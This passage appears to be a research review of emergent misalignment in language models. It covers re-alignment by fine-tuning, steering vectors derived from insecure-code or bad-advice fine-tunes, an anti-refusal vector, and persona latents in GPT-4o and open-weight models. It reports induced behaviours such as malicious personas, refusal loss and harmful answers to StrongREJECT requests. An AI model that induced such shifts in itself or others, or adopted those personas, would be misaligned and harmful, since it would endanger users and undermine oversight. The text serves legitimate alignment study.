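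Running the missing test on the main 44 prompts could not have shown an improvement, because GPT-4o already scored 0% for misalignment. The grading rules also exclude most possible improvements, because an answer counts as misaligned only if it shows malicious intent or promotes something illegal or unethical. Merely unhelpful answers don't count, nor do answers that express an odd wish for power when the question invites it. The results therefore show re-alignment, but not whether steering can improve on the baseline.

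The original GPT-4o had a little room to improve on the wider set of prompts. It wrote vulnerable code in 8% of cases, complied with harmful requests in 10% and pretended to use tools in 12%. Subtracting latent #10 seems unlikely to improve the last two, since adding it barely changed harmful compliance (11%) and reduced pretended tool use. Subtracting it might reduce vulnerable code, which rose from 8% to 36% when the latent was added, though the two effects could still be unequal in log-odds.

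A "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI built without safety training, would have been another useful test case. It scored 7% on the main test, mostly because it recommended suicide to users with everyday problems or gave unprompted insults or reckless instructions. That score is high enough to detect an improvement, and it reflects the model's normal behaviour rather than the effects of bad-advice training.

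The latent's activation level is more sensitive than the misalignment rate. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment rate was still zero. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which had a 0% misalignment rate on the main evaluation. An experimenter could use it to detect a hidden problem, but not to measure unusual goodness, since a latent's activation can't go below zero.

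### Re-alignment by fine-tuning

More training can also reverse emergent misalignment. The insecure-code model scored 17.7% in this experiment before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on correct answers, four per training step.

| Training steps | Correct examples seen | Misalignment after secure code | Misalignment after good health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 20 | 15.0% | 12.9% |
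| 10 | 40 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 120 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 35 | 140 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The last 0.1% was a single ambiguous answer. Health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, so good behaviour also generalises from narrow data.

After 180 steps of re-alignment, some scores on the wider set of behaviours had not fully returned to normal. The model re-aligned with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one re-aligned with secure code. Its toxic persona latent also became less active, but didn't return to its original level. On this evidence, a short period of training on good data moves a misaligned model back towards the original model's behaviour, but not past it.

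Copies of the original GPT-4o fine-tuned on correct advice stayed at or near 0% misalignment, but this test could not have shown an improvement because the original model already scored about 0%. The helpful-only model had a 7% baseline, which left room for improvement. Training it on good synthetic data either reduced misalignment or left it about the same, so good data seems able to improve on a model's starting point. Harmless data isn't reliably beneficial, though, since training the same model on ordinary human-written datasets raised its misalignment to as much as three times the baseline.

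Others have since found that re-alignment works across many kinds of data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, combined three subjects with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising, to make 12 datasets. They misaligned open-weight models from three families by training them on bad data from one dataset at a time, then re-aligned them with good data from each of the 12. Misalignment spread most strongly to prompts with the same task as the bad data. Re-alignment hardly depended on the task, and most of the good datasets brought misalignment close to zero. This is a separate asymmetry that favours re-alignment, though again only as far as restoring the model's normal behaviour.

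Re-alignment doesn't always succeed. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) covers models of three sizes and reports that re-alignment partly or fully reversed harmfulness in all but one case. The exception was the smallest model trained on code, whose average harmfulness went from 0.21 to 0.23 after re-alignment. That rise is tiny compared with the variation in scores, so re-alignment probably had no effect there.

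The speed of re-alignment is harder to trust. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At first the result looked even more dramatic than OpenAI's. Misalignment dropped steeply after about 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

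They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the re-aligned model again. They conclude that rapid re-alignment "largely" disappears when length is controlled, but their detailed results support a narrower claim. They still describe a trend of re-alignment in the length-matched run, and the clearest change is that the model no longer seemed immune to further bad data. Length also makes any count of examples harder to interpret, because 40 long answers contain more text to learn from than 40 short ones.

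The finding doesn't transfer directly to GPT-4o. Rao and colleagues mostly studied one dataset on one much smaller model, and measured misalignment with only eight questions. In the GPT-4o experiment, secure code and health advice gave similar curves despite their very different formats, which is weak evidence against an explanation based on length alone. Repeating that experiment with matched lengths would show whether 120 examples are enough, and training the model on insecure code again would show whether the repair lasts.

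## Steering vectors made from narrow bad data

Steering works equally well in both directions only if its good effects are as broad as its bad ones. Vectors made from narrow bad data are useful for testing breadth because the data covers only one subject, so any harm in other subjects must come from something more general.

### An insecure-code vector

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, built such a vector for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight chat model with 64 layers. They fine-tuned a copy on insecure code, then gave the original and the copy the same 6,000 coding requests, without answers. At each layer $\ell$ they averaged the activations over each request, then over all the requests, and subtracted:

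$$v_\ell = \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{fine-tuned}) - \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{original}).$$

Both models processed identical text, so $v_\ell$ is the average shift that fine-tuning caused. Cao and colleagues added three times this shift to the original model at layers 22 to 25, while it processed a prompt and generated the first few tokens of its answer.

They tested the steered model on StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, two sets of requests that a safe model should refuse. Together these contain 613 requests in 16 categories, such as fraud, malware and disinformation. The score is the share of all requests that received a harmful and coherent answer. The vector produced harmful answers in all 16 categories, and similar vectors worked in five other models (all figures are percentages):

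| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
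| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

Steering did more harm than fine-tuning in every model, but the steered models received three times the average shift, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, adding the shift at its natural size to layers 0 to 15 produced one harmful answer in 313, so the average shift alone doesn't explain the fine-tuned model's behaviour. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* similarly reports that vectors derived from other fine-tunes only partly reproduced the effect when applied at a single layer.

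The steered model's harmful answers also contained less unrequested programming content than the fine-tuned model's. On a 100-point scale of this carryover, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B averaged 40 on StrongREJECT and the steered one averaged 11. Vectors made from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice also raised the rate of harmful answers, so the effect isn't specific to code.

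### Broad malice or lost refusals

The 16 categories cover many subjects but mostly test refusal. The original Qwen3.5-27B refused all 313 StrongREJECT requests. A vector that weakened refusal would raise the score in every category, even if the model had not become malicious. Betley and colleagues distinguished emergent misalignment from ordinary jailbreaking because their models could still refuse harmful requests while giving malicious answers to innocent questions.

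As a control, Cao and colleagues built a second vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code. It produced no harmful answers on either test, so not every vector from coding data has the same effect. Nearly all of its answers were coherent, so garbled text doesn't explain the zero. However, they didn't scale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may have steered the model less strongly. The secure-code model, without steering, gave harmful answers to 9.9% of StrongREJECT requests and 15.0% of HEx-PHI requests. Training on harmless code had weakened its refusals in some way that the vector, an average shift, didn't capture.

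Nadaf provides better evidence of broad malice, from a test that included open-ended questions with no harmful request. When steering along the persona subspace made an ordinary model misaligned, at least 98% of responses stayed coherent, and a random vector of the same length caused no misalignment. Nadaf also compared three models fine-tuned separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 versus 0.11 for random fine-tunes.

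In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes on its training prompts and those it causes on unrelated evaluation prompts. This helps explain how a vector that Cao and colleagues computed only from coding requests could affect answers about fraud. Zhang and colleagues also describe the misalignment from narrow fine-tuning as broad but uneven across questions.

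### Strength, layer and model size

With the vector applied at layers 0 to 15, the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5. It then fell to 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5 because most answers became incoherent. At a strength of 3, only 63 of the 313 answers were coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. At 5, only four were coherent.

The choice of layers also made a large difference. At a strength of 3, steering layers 19 to 23 gave 10.2%, layers 21 to 24 gave 14.4% and layers 22 to 25 gave 33.6%. Steering only layers 24 and 25 gave 0.3%. Cao and colleagues take this last result to mean that later layers don't produce the effect, but steering two layers instead of four also makes the total push smaller.

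The figure for layers 22 to 25 differs by ten points from the 23.3% in the main experiment, which used the same model, test, layers and strength. This gap is unexplained and is larger than the difference between steering and fine-tuning in Qwen3.5-27B on that test, so the ranking of those two methods is uncertain.

The evidence on model size is weak. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model gave the fewest harmful answers under steering, but the 9B model gave more than the 27B model on HEx-PHI. The number of steered layers also varied between models.

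### A vector from one example

A steering vector trained on even a single example can affect a model's behavior on other subjects. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) used gradient descent to find four vectors, each of which made Qwen2.5-Coder-14B more likely to respond to an innocent request with a different piece of malicious code. Dunefsky then asked the steered model the eight open-ended questions from the original work on emergent misalignment.

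The code vectors alone often made the model refuse, so Dunefsky added a second vector that suppressed refusals. Harmful answers became much more common with both vectors. When the model was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, 2 to 27 of the first 100 answers mentioned surveillance, depending on the code vector. No answers mentioned it without steering or with the anti-refusal vector alone.

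The anti-refusal vector does account for some of the other changes. On a question about gender roles, it alone raised the number of answers containing the word "nurturing" from 0 to 26 out of 100.

Dunefsky hoped to find a single, simple representation of misalignment but concluded that the vectors only partly qualify. Their pairwise cosine similarities (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, which is far above chance in a space of 5,120 dimensions but too low for them to be the same direction. A vector optimised to produce an openly murderous sentence had similarities of only 0.08 to 0.11 with the code vectors. Because these vectors point in different directions, their opposites do too, so reversing them wouldn't give a single "aligned" direction either.

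Dunefsky also doubted that stronger steering would help. At low strengths, one code vector produced general talk of suppressing dissent, but at high strengths the answers turned to hacking and code. Dunefsky's "extremely speculative" explanation is that a weak vector has to fit the question, so only its general meaning comes through, while a strong one displaces the question. When a commenter asked whether the average of the vectors would work, Dunefsky tried it and found misaligned answers in a quick look at the samples. This suggests the vectors share a useful component.

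### Exploitation without deception

Some bad directions affect only part of what people would call bad character. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, studied the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They had the model respond to 140 personality-test items, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and looked for autoencoder latents that separated the two sets of responses. They then steered with the top three, whose labels concerned manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences.

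At a steering strength of 0.4, the model's average score on 12 everyday dilemmas rose from 1.38 to 2.15, on a scale where 5 is the darkest choice. It became more willing to report a colleague's error for personal advantage (from 2.0 to 4.0) and to retaliate against an insult (from 2.0 to 3.4). It stayed at the minimum of 1 on the two deception items (letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer). Its choices also didn't change in a separate game where it could mislead another player for gain.

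The game is weak evidence, because even a prompt telling the model to be deeply Machiavellian didn't change its choices. The two deception items are more informative, because the same prompt changed the model's answers to them and steering didn't. The prompt raised the 12-item average to 4.83, which is possible only if the deception items averaged at least 4.

Still, "deception" has a narrow meaning here. Steering also made the model more willing to leave a profitable misunderstanding uncorrected, claim credit for a team's work and hide an infection from a partner, all of which many people would call deceptive. Deception isn't generally hard to steer, either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that it is among the most steerable behaviours when it has its own vector.

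Berg and Lulla argue that the three latents represent separate parts of antisocial behaviour. Each did have a different profile. For example, the manipulation latent affected exploitation but not aggression. Their averages don't support their other claim, that the combined effect exceeded the sum of the individual ones. The separate increases of 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32 add up to 0.85, slightly more than the 0.77 from all three together.

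### The mirror experiment

If these effects were symmetric, adding a vector made from narrow good data, or subtracting one made from narrow bad data, would make an ordinary aligned model behave better in general. None of these studies tested this fully, though several tested part of it.

Cao and colleagues used only positive strengths. Their secure-code vector comes closest to a vector made from narrow good data, but they added it to a model that already gave no harmful answers, so the test could not show an improvement. Subtracting the insecure-code vector from Llama3.1-8B could have shown a small one, since the unsteered model gave 13 harmful answers to the 300 HEx-PHI requests. Even then, fewer harmful answers could just mean that the model refused more requests of every kind. Dunefsky reports no results for negative strengths or for a vector optimised towards good code.

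Berg and Lulla did reverse the sign on an ordinary model, although their latents came from personality tests and not from narrow training data. On most measures, −0.4 did not produce the opposite of +0.4:

| Measure | −0.4 | Unsteered | +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark choices in everyday dilemmas (1–5) | 1.33 | 1.38 | 2.15 |
| Self-reported Machiavellianism (1–5) | 2.64 | 3.00 | 3.56 |
| Self-reported narcissism (1–5) | 3.47 | about 3.0 | about 3.4 |
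| Self-reported psychopathy (1–5) | 1.43 | 1.65 | 3.00 |
| Callousness (1–5) | 2.10 | 1.77 | 3.73 |
| Recognising others' emotions (1–5) | 4.42 | 3.92 | 3.50 |
| Endorsing harm for little benefit | 40% | 20% | 48% |
| Endorsing harm for a large benefit | 36% | 20% | 50% |

On the everyday dilemmas, the unsteered model already scored close to the minimum, so its score had little room to fall. That can't explain the other rows, where callousness, narcissism and endorsement of harm rose whichever way Berg and Lulla steered. Endorsement of harm also rose when they used latents chosen only for labels such as "narcissistic", which had no clear effect on the everyday dilemmas. The harm measure may therefore respond to almost any strong disturbance. The improvement in recognising emotions is real but morally ambiguous, since a manipulator needs the same skill.

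In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) both added and subtracted the same kind of vector as Cao and colleagues, but only in a model that was already misaligned. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on racist answers about photographs of faces, which raised its misalignment score on unrelated images from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100. Adding half the average shift at layer 20 raised the score further, to 79.2. Subtracting 1.1 times the shift lowered it to 55.3, and subtracting 1.7 times lowered it to 50.4. If fine-tuning had only added this vector, subtracting it about once should have brought the score back to around 1.4. Fine-tuning on harmless data from an unrelated subject lowered the score somewhat more than subtracting the vector did, to 40.8.

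Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that subtracting the misaligned persona's vector while fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice made the model more broadly misaligned. Nadaf reports that the rate rose from 24% to 51% in a 7-billion-parameter model, with one training run per condition. A random vector of the same length lowered the rate. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that subtraction pushes the activations to the far side of the persona direction, and training compensates by pushing them back.

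The best evidence that narrow good data can have broad effects comes from fine-tuning. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral 7B that had no safety training and gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of test prompts. They fine-tuned copies on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers about a single subject, either harassment or illegal acts. On a general safety test, the rate of harmful responses fell by about 56 percentage points even for the worst fine-tuned model. The models also improved on subjects that Del Pinal and colleagues had filtered out of the training data.

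More refusals could explain those gains, but probably not everything the models learned. The safe answers followed one of four ethical outlooks. Training on consequentialist answers, for instance, also made a model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with rule-based ones. Narrow good data can therefore shift a model's wider character. But the starting model was far less safe than a normal assistant, so the experiment doesn't show that an already aligned model would improve.

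Results from Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering along a good direction may improve the targeted trait more than it improves overall alignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, then steered it with an honesty vector from the original model. Its honesty score rose from 46.2% to 79.4%, well above the original model's 56.3%, but its misalignment rate fell only from 40.7% to 24.2%, compared with zero for the original model.

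## The helpful-assistant latents in GPT-4o

Training GPT-4o on bad advice activates the toxic persona latent and suppresses latents connected with being a helpful assistant. In a December 2025 post for OpenAI, Tom Dupré la Tour, who also worked on the toxic persona study, showed that adding some of these suppressed latents back repairs misaligned models. Subtracting them from the original GPT-4o does much less damage than this result might lead you to expect.

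### Restoring latents and removing them

Dupré la Tour reused the model-diffing procedure and the autoencoder from the earlier study, but selected the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most during bad-advice training instead of those whose activation rose most. Negative numbers give their rank, so latent #−1 had the largest drop in activation.

The main test was whether restoring a latent would re-align a misaligned model. Dupré la Tour added each latent's direction to the misaligned copies of GPT-4o at every token, with a strength of 0.4 times the median activation length. Several latents reduced misalignment. A second test subtracted the direction from the original GPT-4o. If losing a single latent were enough to cause emergent misalignment, this should have made the well-behaved model malicious.

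An early version of the work, which Wang and colleagues added to their paper as an appendix in August 2025, describes many of the best repairing latents as having no ability to misalign the original model. The December post uses the milder phrase "limited ability", so the asymmetry is probably a matter of degree. The toxic persona latents, however, can both cause misalignment and reduce it.

Dupré la Tour takes this as a sign that the two kinds of latents have different causal roles. The toxic persona latents are active drivers, so turning one up is enough to produce misalignment. The assistant latents are protective features. Turning them up counters misalignment that something else is driving, but turning them down isn't enough to produce it.

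The distinction between drivers and protective features implies that they differ in more than sign. If drivers just raised the log-odds of a malicious answer and protective features lowered them, subtracting a protective feature would be equivalent to adding a driver of the same strength. For the two roles to differ in kind, their effects have to interact, for example because protective features matter only when a misaligned persona is already active.

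Dupré la Tour also speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing its default one. The work includes no test of this on a harmless persona, such as a pirate or a poet, which would be a good way to separate the effects of losing the assistant persona from those of gaining a villainous one.

### Why latent #−1 looks like the assistant

Latent #−1, whose activation fell most, was also the best at repairing the misaligned models. Adding it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, including some that had given misaligned answers about 60% of the time. Every other latent that reduced misalignment made the models less coherent.

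On web pages, this latent is most active on instructional, consumer-oriented explanations, which Dupré la Tour found reminiscent of ChatGPT's usual tone. In chats, it is most active on the last of the three tokens that open the assistant's turn, where it is more active than any other latent in the autoencoder. It is also slightly active on the word "ChatGPT" in the system prompt, on "you" in the user's message, and on many tokens of the assistant's reply.

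In another test, the model answered the same questions once in the assistant's role and once in the user's. Latent #−1 ranked ninth among latents that were more active in the assistant's answers. Because the questions were the same, the difference in activity must have something to do with who is speaking.

Steering gave similar results. GPT-5 compared answers from the two directions and described those with the latent added as "clear, neutral, practical advice" and those with it subtracted as "creative, abstract, and whimsical". The opposite of the assistant along this direction is therefore closer to a dreamy storyteller than to a villain. Because GPT-5 was comparing the two sets of answers with each other, its descriptions don't show how far either set is from GPT-4o's normal style.

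These observations are good evidence that the latent is related to the assistant role, but weaker evidence that it represents the assistant's whole character. Anthropic describes the Assistant as one of many characters a model learns to simulate, which later training then selects. Such a character should include values as well as a manner of speaking, but a latent that only marks the start of a practical explanation would fit nearly all of the observations above.

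### Tone and role more than morality

The other strong repairing latents are similar. The right-hand column of this table lists some of the words whose output vectors are closest in direction to each latent, which gives a rough idea of the words it promotes.

| Latent | Text on which it is most active | Associated words |
|---|---|---|
| #−1 | Instructional explanations | Generally, Suggestions, Depends |
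| #−66 | Obituaries and other sad news | tragic, sadly, unfortunately |
| #−348 | Answers in question-and-answer text | Answer, reply, theoretically |
| #−505 | Directive advice | responsibly, reasonable, respectfully |
| #−950 | Lifestyle advice | dignity, ethical, sustainable |
| #−860 | Supportive anecdotes from peers | Suggestions, temporary |
| #−249 | Legal, financial and regulatory text | unidentified, packages, tracking |

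Two of these, #−505 and #−950, have some moral content. Most concern a format, a register or giving advice, and regulatory jargon, for example, is hard to connect with morality. Yet restoring any of them made malicious models less malicious. The most likely reason is that a model that sounds like a sober adviser no longer sounds like a comic-book villain, whether or not its values have changed.

Vetter and colleagues found something similar in smaller open-weight models. Adding back a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice from 22.92% to 1.67%. In a Gemma 2 model, a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.50% to 1.25%, though neither feature is obviously a moral concept. They don't describe subtracting such features from an aligned model, so their results don't show whether the asymmetry also holds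 in these models.

It's also unclear how complete the repair of GPT-4o was. A model could stop recommending bank robbery on the test prompts and still give the bad advice about cars that it learned in training.

### Selection

Selection explains some of the contrast between the two groups of latents. Wang and colleagues picked the toxic latents for their power to misalign the original model, whereas the best assistant latents are those that did most to repair misaligned models. Each group should therefore look strongest at the task it was chosen for. In the August appendix, they caution that the assistant latents may seem to be better repairers partly because of selection, but they do not mention that selection may also make these latents seem weaker at causing misalignment.

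Selection can't be the whole explanation, because the toxic latents also worked on the task they were not chosen for. That may just mean repair is the easier task. A comparison with random latents would help. Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025) included one in a related study, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, but the post on assistant latents doesn't describe one.

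The search could also have missed latents whose loss really does cause misalignment. As Dupré la Tour and Mossing point out, the latents that change most during training need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. They tried ranking latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to a given answer. For latent $i$ at token $t$, the estimate is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

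Here $d_i$ is the latent's direction, $a_t$ is the activation, and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g_t$ measures how the model's loss on the answer changes with the activation. A latent scores highly if the activation lies further along its direction than usual and if moving it that way makes the answer more likely.

They applied this to 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information. Each pair had one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt, and they ranked latents by the difference in attribution between the two. The top 100 latents included more that could steer toward or away from misalignment than the 100 latents whose activation had changed most. The latents at the bottom of the ranking should be those that most favoured the aligned answers, which would make them better candidates for protective features than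 latents chosen for a fall in activation. The study reports only on the top of the ranking.

### Strength and redundancy

A single steering strength may not suit every latent. Wang and colleagues screened latents at 0.4, which they considered a good compromise between interesting behaviour and coherent text for most latents, then tuned the strength separately for the best toxic latents. A latent that misaligns the original model only at −0.6 would appear purely protective if tested only at −0.4.

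Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tuned the steering strength separately for each shortlisted latent in a Llama model, whether it had risen or fallen, and recorded the strongest effect it could achieve within a limit on incoherence. This is a fairer comparison, but they had shortlisted latents by screening for the ability to both cause and repair misalignment, which would have excluded any purely protective latent.

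Weak steering is not a very convincing explanation for latent #−1, because reversing the latent seems to have changed the style of the answers quite a lot.

Redundancy is more plausible, particularly for the latents related to advice and answers. Suppose ten latents each contribute one unit to the assistant persona, which holds as long as the total is at least five. Removing one leaves nine, so the persona shows no visible change. In a misaligned model that has dropped to two units, a strong push along any one latent could restore the total. Testing latents one at a time would then show that adding one helps, but would miss that removing all ten destroys the persona. Dupré la Tour tested latents individually, so the obvious next experiment is to subtract several at once from the original model.

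Indirect evidence suggests that features can substitute for one another. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised their model during fine-tuning whenever a selected latent moved in the misaligned direction from its original level. Averaged over six subjects, this cut emergent misalignment by 93% and raised incoherent output by only 2.72 percentage points. But with prolonged training the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. The penalised latents carried misalignment rather than protecting against it, so the parallel with protective features is suggestive at best.

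### What the grader leaves out

The grading rules are a bigger problem because they penalise only malice. Subtracting latent #−1 could remove the assistant persona and turn GPT-4o into a whimsical poet without raising its misalignment score. That result would still support the claim that losing the assistant persona doesn't by itself produce malice, but not the claim that the latent has little effect when reversed.

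Even a latent with equal effects in both directions could look one-sided, because the two tests start from different misalignment rates. Suppose adding a latent lowers the log-odds of a misaligned answer by 5, and subtracting it raises them by 5. A misaligned model at 60% would fall to 1%, which is close to what latent #−1 achieved. The original GPT-4o scored 0%, but its true rate is presumably a little above that. If the true rate is 0.01%, subtracting the latent would raise it to only 1.5%, but if it is 0.1%, subtracting the latent would raise it to 13%. The measured score of 0% isn't precise enough to distinguish these cases.

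On this scale, the toxic persona latent may be the more lopsided of the two. When Wang and colleagues added it to GPT-4o, misalignment rose from 0.01% to 57%, a shift of about 9.5 in log-odds. An equal shift the other way would cut a model's misalignment from 60% to about 0.01%, but subtracting the latent left the model trained on bad legal advice partly misaligned. These numbers are only rough, because the calculation makes the doubtful assumption that log-odds keep changing linearly under strong steering.

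The low starting rate can't explain the difference between the two groups of latents, since both sets of tests on the original model began at 0%. Adding a toxic latent pushes GPT-4o toward malice much more than subtracting an assistant latent does at the strength tested. But the experiment doesn't establish that an assistant latent itself has a stronger effect in one direction than the other.

### The missing test for gains

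The post reports no attempt to improve the original GPT-4o by adding assistant latents. It measures benefits only in models that training on bad advice had already misaligned, so these are cases of re-alignment. On the main 44 prompts, the original model had no room to improve, for the same reason as with the toxic persona latent.

The helpful-only version of GPT-4o, with its 7% baseline, would again be a better subject. If latent #−1 mainly gives the model a calm, practical manner, adding it might well reduce that version's unprompted suicide recommendations. It might also make the model more willing to give practical advice on harmful requests, so a fair test would need to measure both effects.

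OpenAI researchers have since looked for broad gains through training instead of steering. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including in areas outside the training scenarios, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Broad improvement therefore seems possible, but nobody has yet shown that turning up the assistant persona latent produces it.

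## Persona latents in four open-weight models

The toxic persona and helpful-assistant latents come from GPT-4o, a closed model that outsiders can't steer. Vetter and colleagues ran similar experiments on four models with public weights and autoencoders: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering a single latent could again make an aligned model misaligned or realign a misaligned one, but the latents that caused the most misalignment were not always the ones whose removal best restored alignment.

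### Choosing the latents

Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned some copies of each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and others on good advice about the same subjects. They then used model diffing, as in the GPT-4o work, but compared each bad-advice copy with a good-advice copy instead of the original model. This comparison cancels out changes that come from the subject matter.

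For each subject, they took the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most, then picked candidates by reading their descriptions. They favoured latents related to jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm among those that rose, and to refusal, safety advice and empathy among those that fell. They tested each latent on the usual eight open-ended questions, with 30 answers per question, and report the highest misalignment rate at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

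### One latent against a whole fine-tune

Of 126 candidates, 25 made an aligned model misaligned.

| Model | Strongest latent | Best rate from steering | Best rate from fine-tuning | Latents that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% | 9 of 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% | 7 of 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9% | 4 of 33 |
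| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 24.6% | 5 of 25 |

Steering clearly had a larger effect than fine-tuning in Gemma 3. The Gemma 2 and Llama results are too close to show which method had the larger effect, given about 240 answers per rate. Llama's security fine-tune reached 27.1%, though 17.9% of its answers were incoherent. The fine-tuning figure for Qwen matches none of the three results Vetter and colleagues list for its individual fine-tunes (20.7%, 21.3% and 26.7%), but steering had a smaller effect than any of them.

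Gemma 3's jailbreak latent resembles the toxic persona in GPT-4o. Adding this latent made the model call itself a "harmful assistant" and propose cruel plans, sometimes with a disclaimer that they were hypothetical. Gemma 2 had no single villainous persona; on the same prompt, its three strongest latents produced a megalomaniac who wanted to be worshipped, a moraliser about gender roles and a speaker rallying people to a cause.

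As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered each of the three smaller models with 50 latents drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. The average best misalignment rate was 0.06% in Gemma 2 and Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the hand-picked latents. So a large change during fine-tuning isn't enough to make a latent harmful, and reading the descriptions helped identify the harmful ones. However, they report no test of whether subtracting random latents repairs a misaligned model, which matters because several latents with no obvious moral content repaired GPT-4o.

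Raising a latent's activation by training isn't enough to cause misalignment either. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that strongly activated 23 of the harmful latents, and many of the pages they found featured villains, domination and mockery. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 pages for a latent raised its activation in 21 of 23 cases. But human-written pages never produced much coherent misalignment, even when reformatted as answers to prompts. The highest rate was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. Synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on the same pages produced more, reaching 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random pages.

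### Two routes to re-alignment

Vetter and colleagues tried to repair the misaligned models in two ways, by subtracting the harmful latents and by adding back latents that bad advice had suppressed. In the models trained on bad medical advice, both worked very well:

| Model | Misalignment before | After subtracting the best harmful latent | After adding a suppressed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
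| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 4.2% | not reported |

The last two columns differ by two or three answers out of 240, so neither route is clearly better. The suppressed latent in Qwen concerns safety and consent warnings. Qwen's starting rate is uncertain, because Vetter and colleagues also give it as 25.4%, but the repair is large in either case. The two figures fit samples of 135 and 240 answers, so they probably come from separate runs.

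Security models were harder to repair. Steering with the best harmful latent still left 8.3% of answers misaligned in Llama and 11.7% in Qwen. The coherence limit may be partly responsible. Three of the four security models gave more than 10% incoherent answers before any steering, which left little room to steer strongly, and Vetter and colleagues had to accept runs with incoherence close to that initial level.

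All of these results come from re-aligning misaligned models. Vetter and colleagues did not steer any aligned model in the good direction, either by subtracting a harmful latent or by adding a suppressed one. Their aligned copies already scored close to zero, so the test could not have shown an improvement.

### Strong inducers are not always strong repairers

Vetter and colleagues conclude that how much misalignment a latent causes when added does not predict how much it removes when subtracted. They point to Qwen and Gemma 2, where the latents that caused the most misalignment failed to repair models across all three subjects. The table gives their results for some of the latents, as percentages of misaligned answers.

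| Model and latent subtracted | Misalignment when added to an aligned model | Medical model | Legal model | Security model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3**, no steering | | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1 | 5.4 | 16.3 | 6.3 |
| AI colonisation | 4.4 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| **Gemma 2**, no steering | | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Megalomaniacal declarations | 35.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
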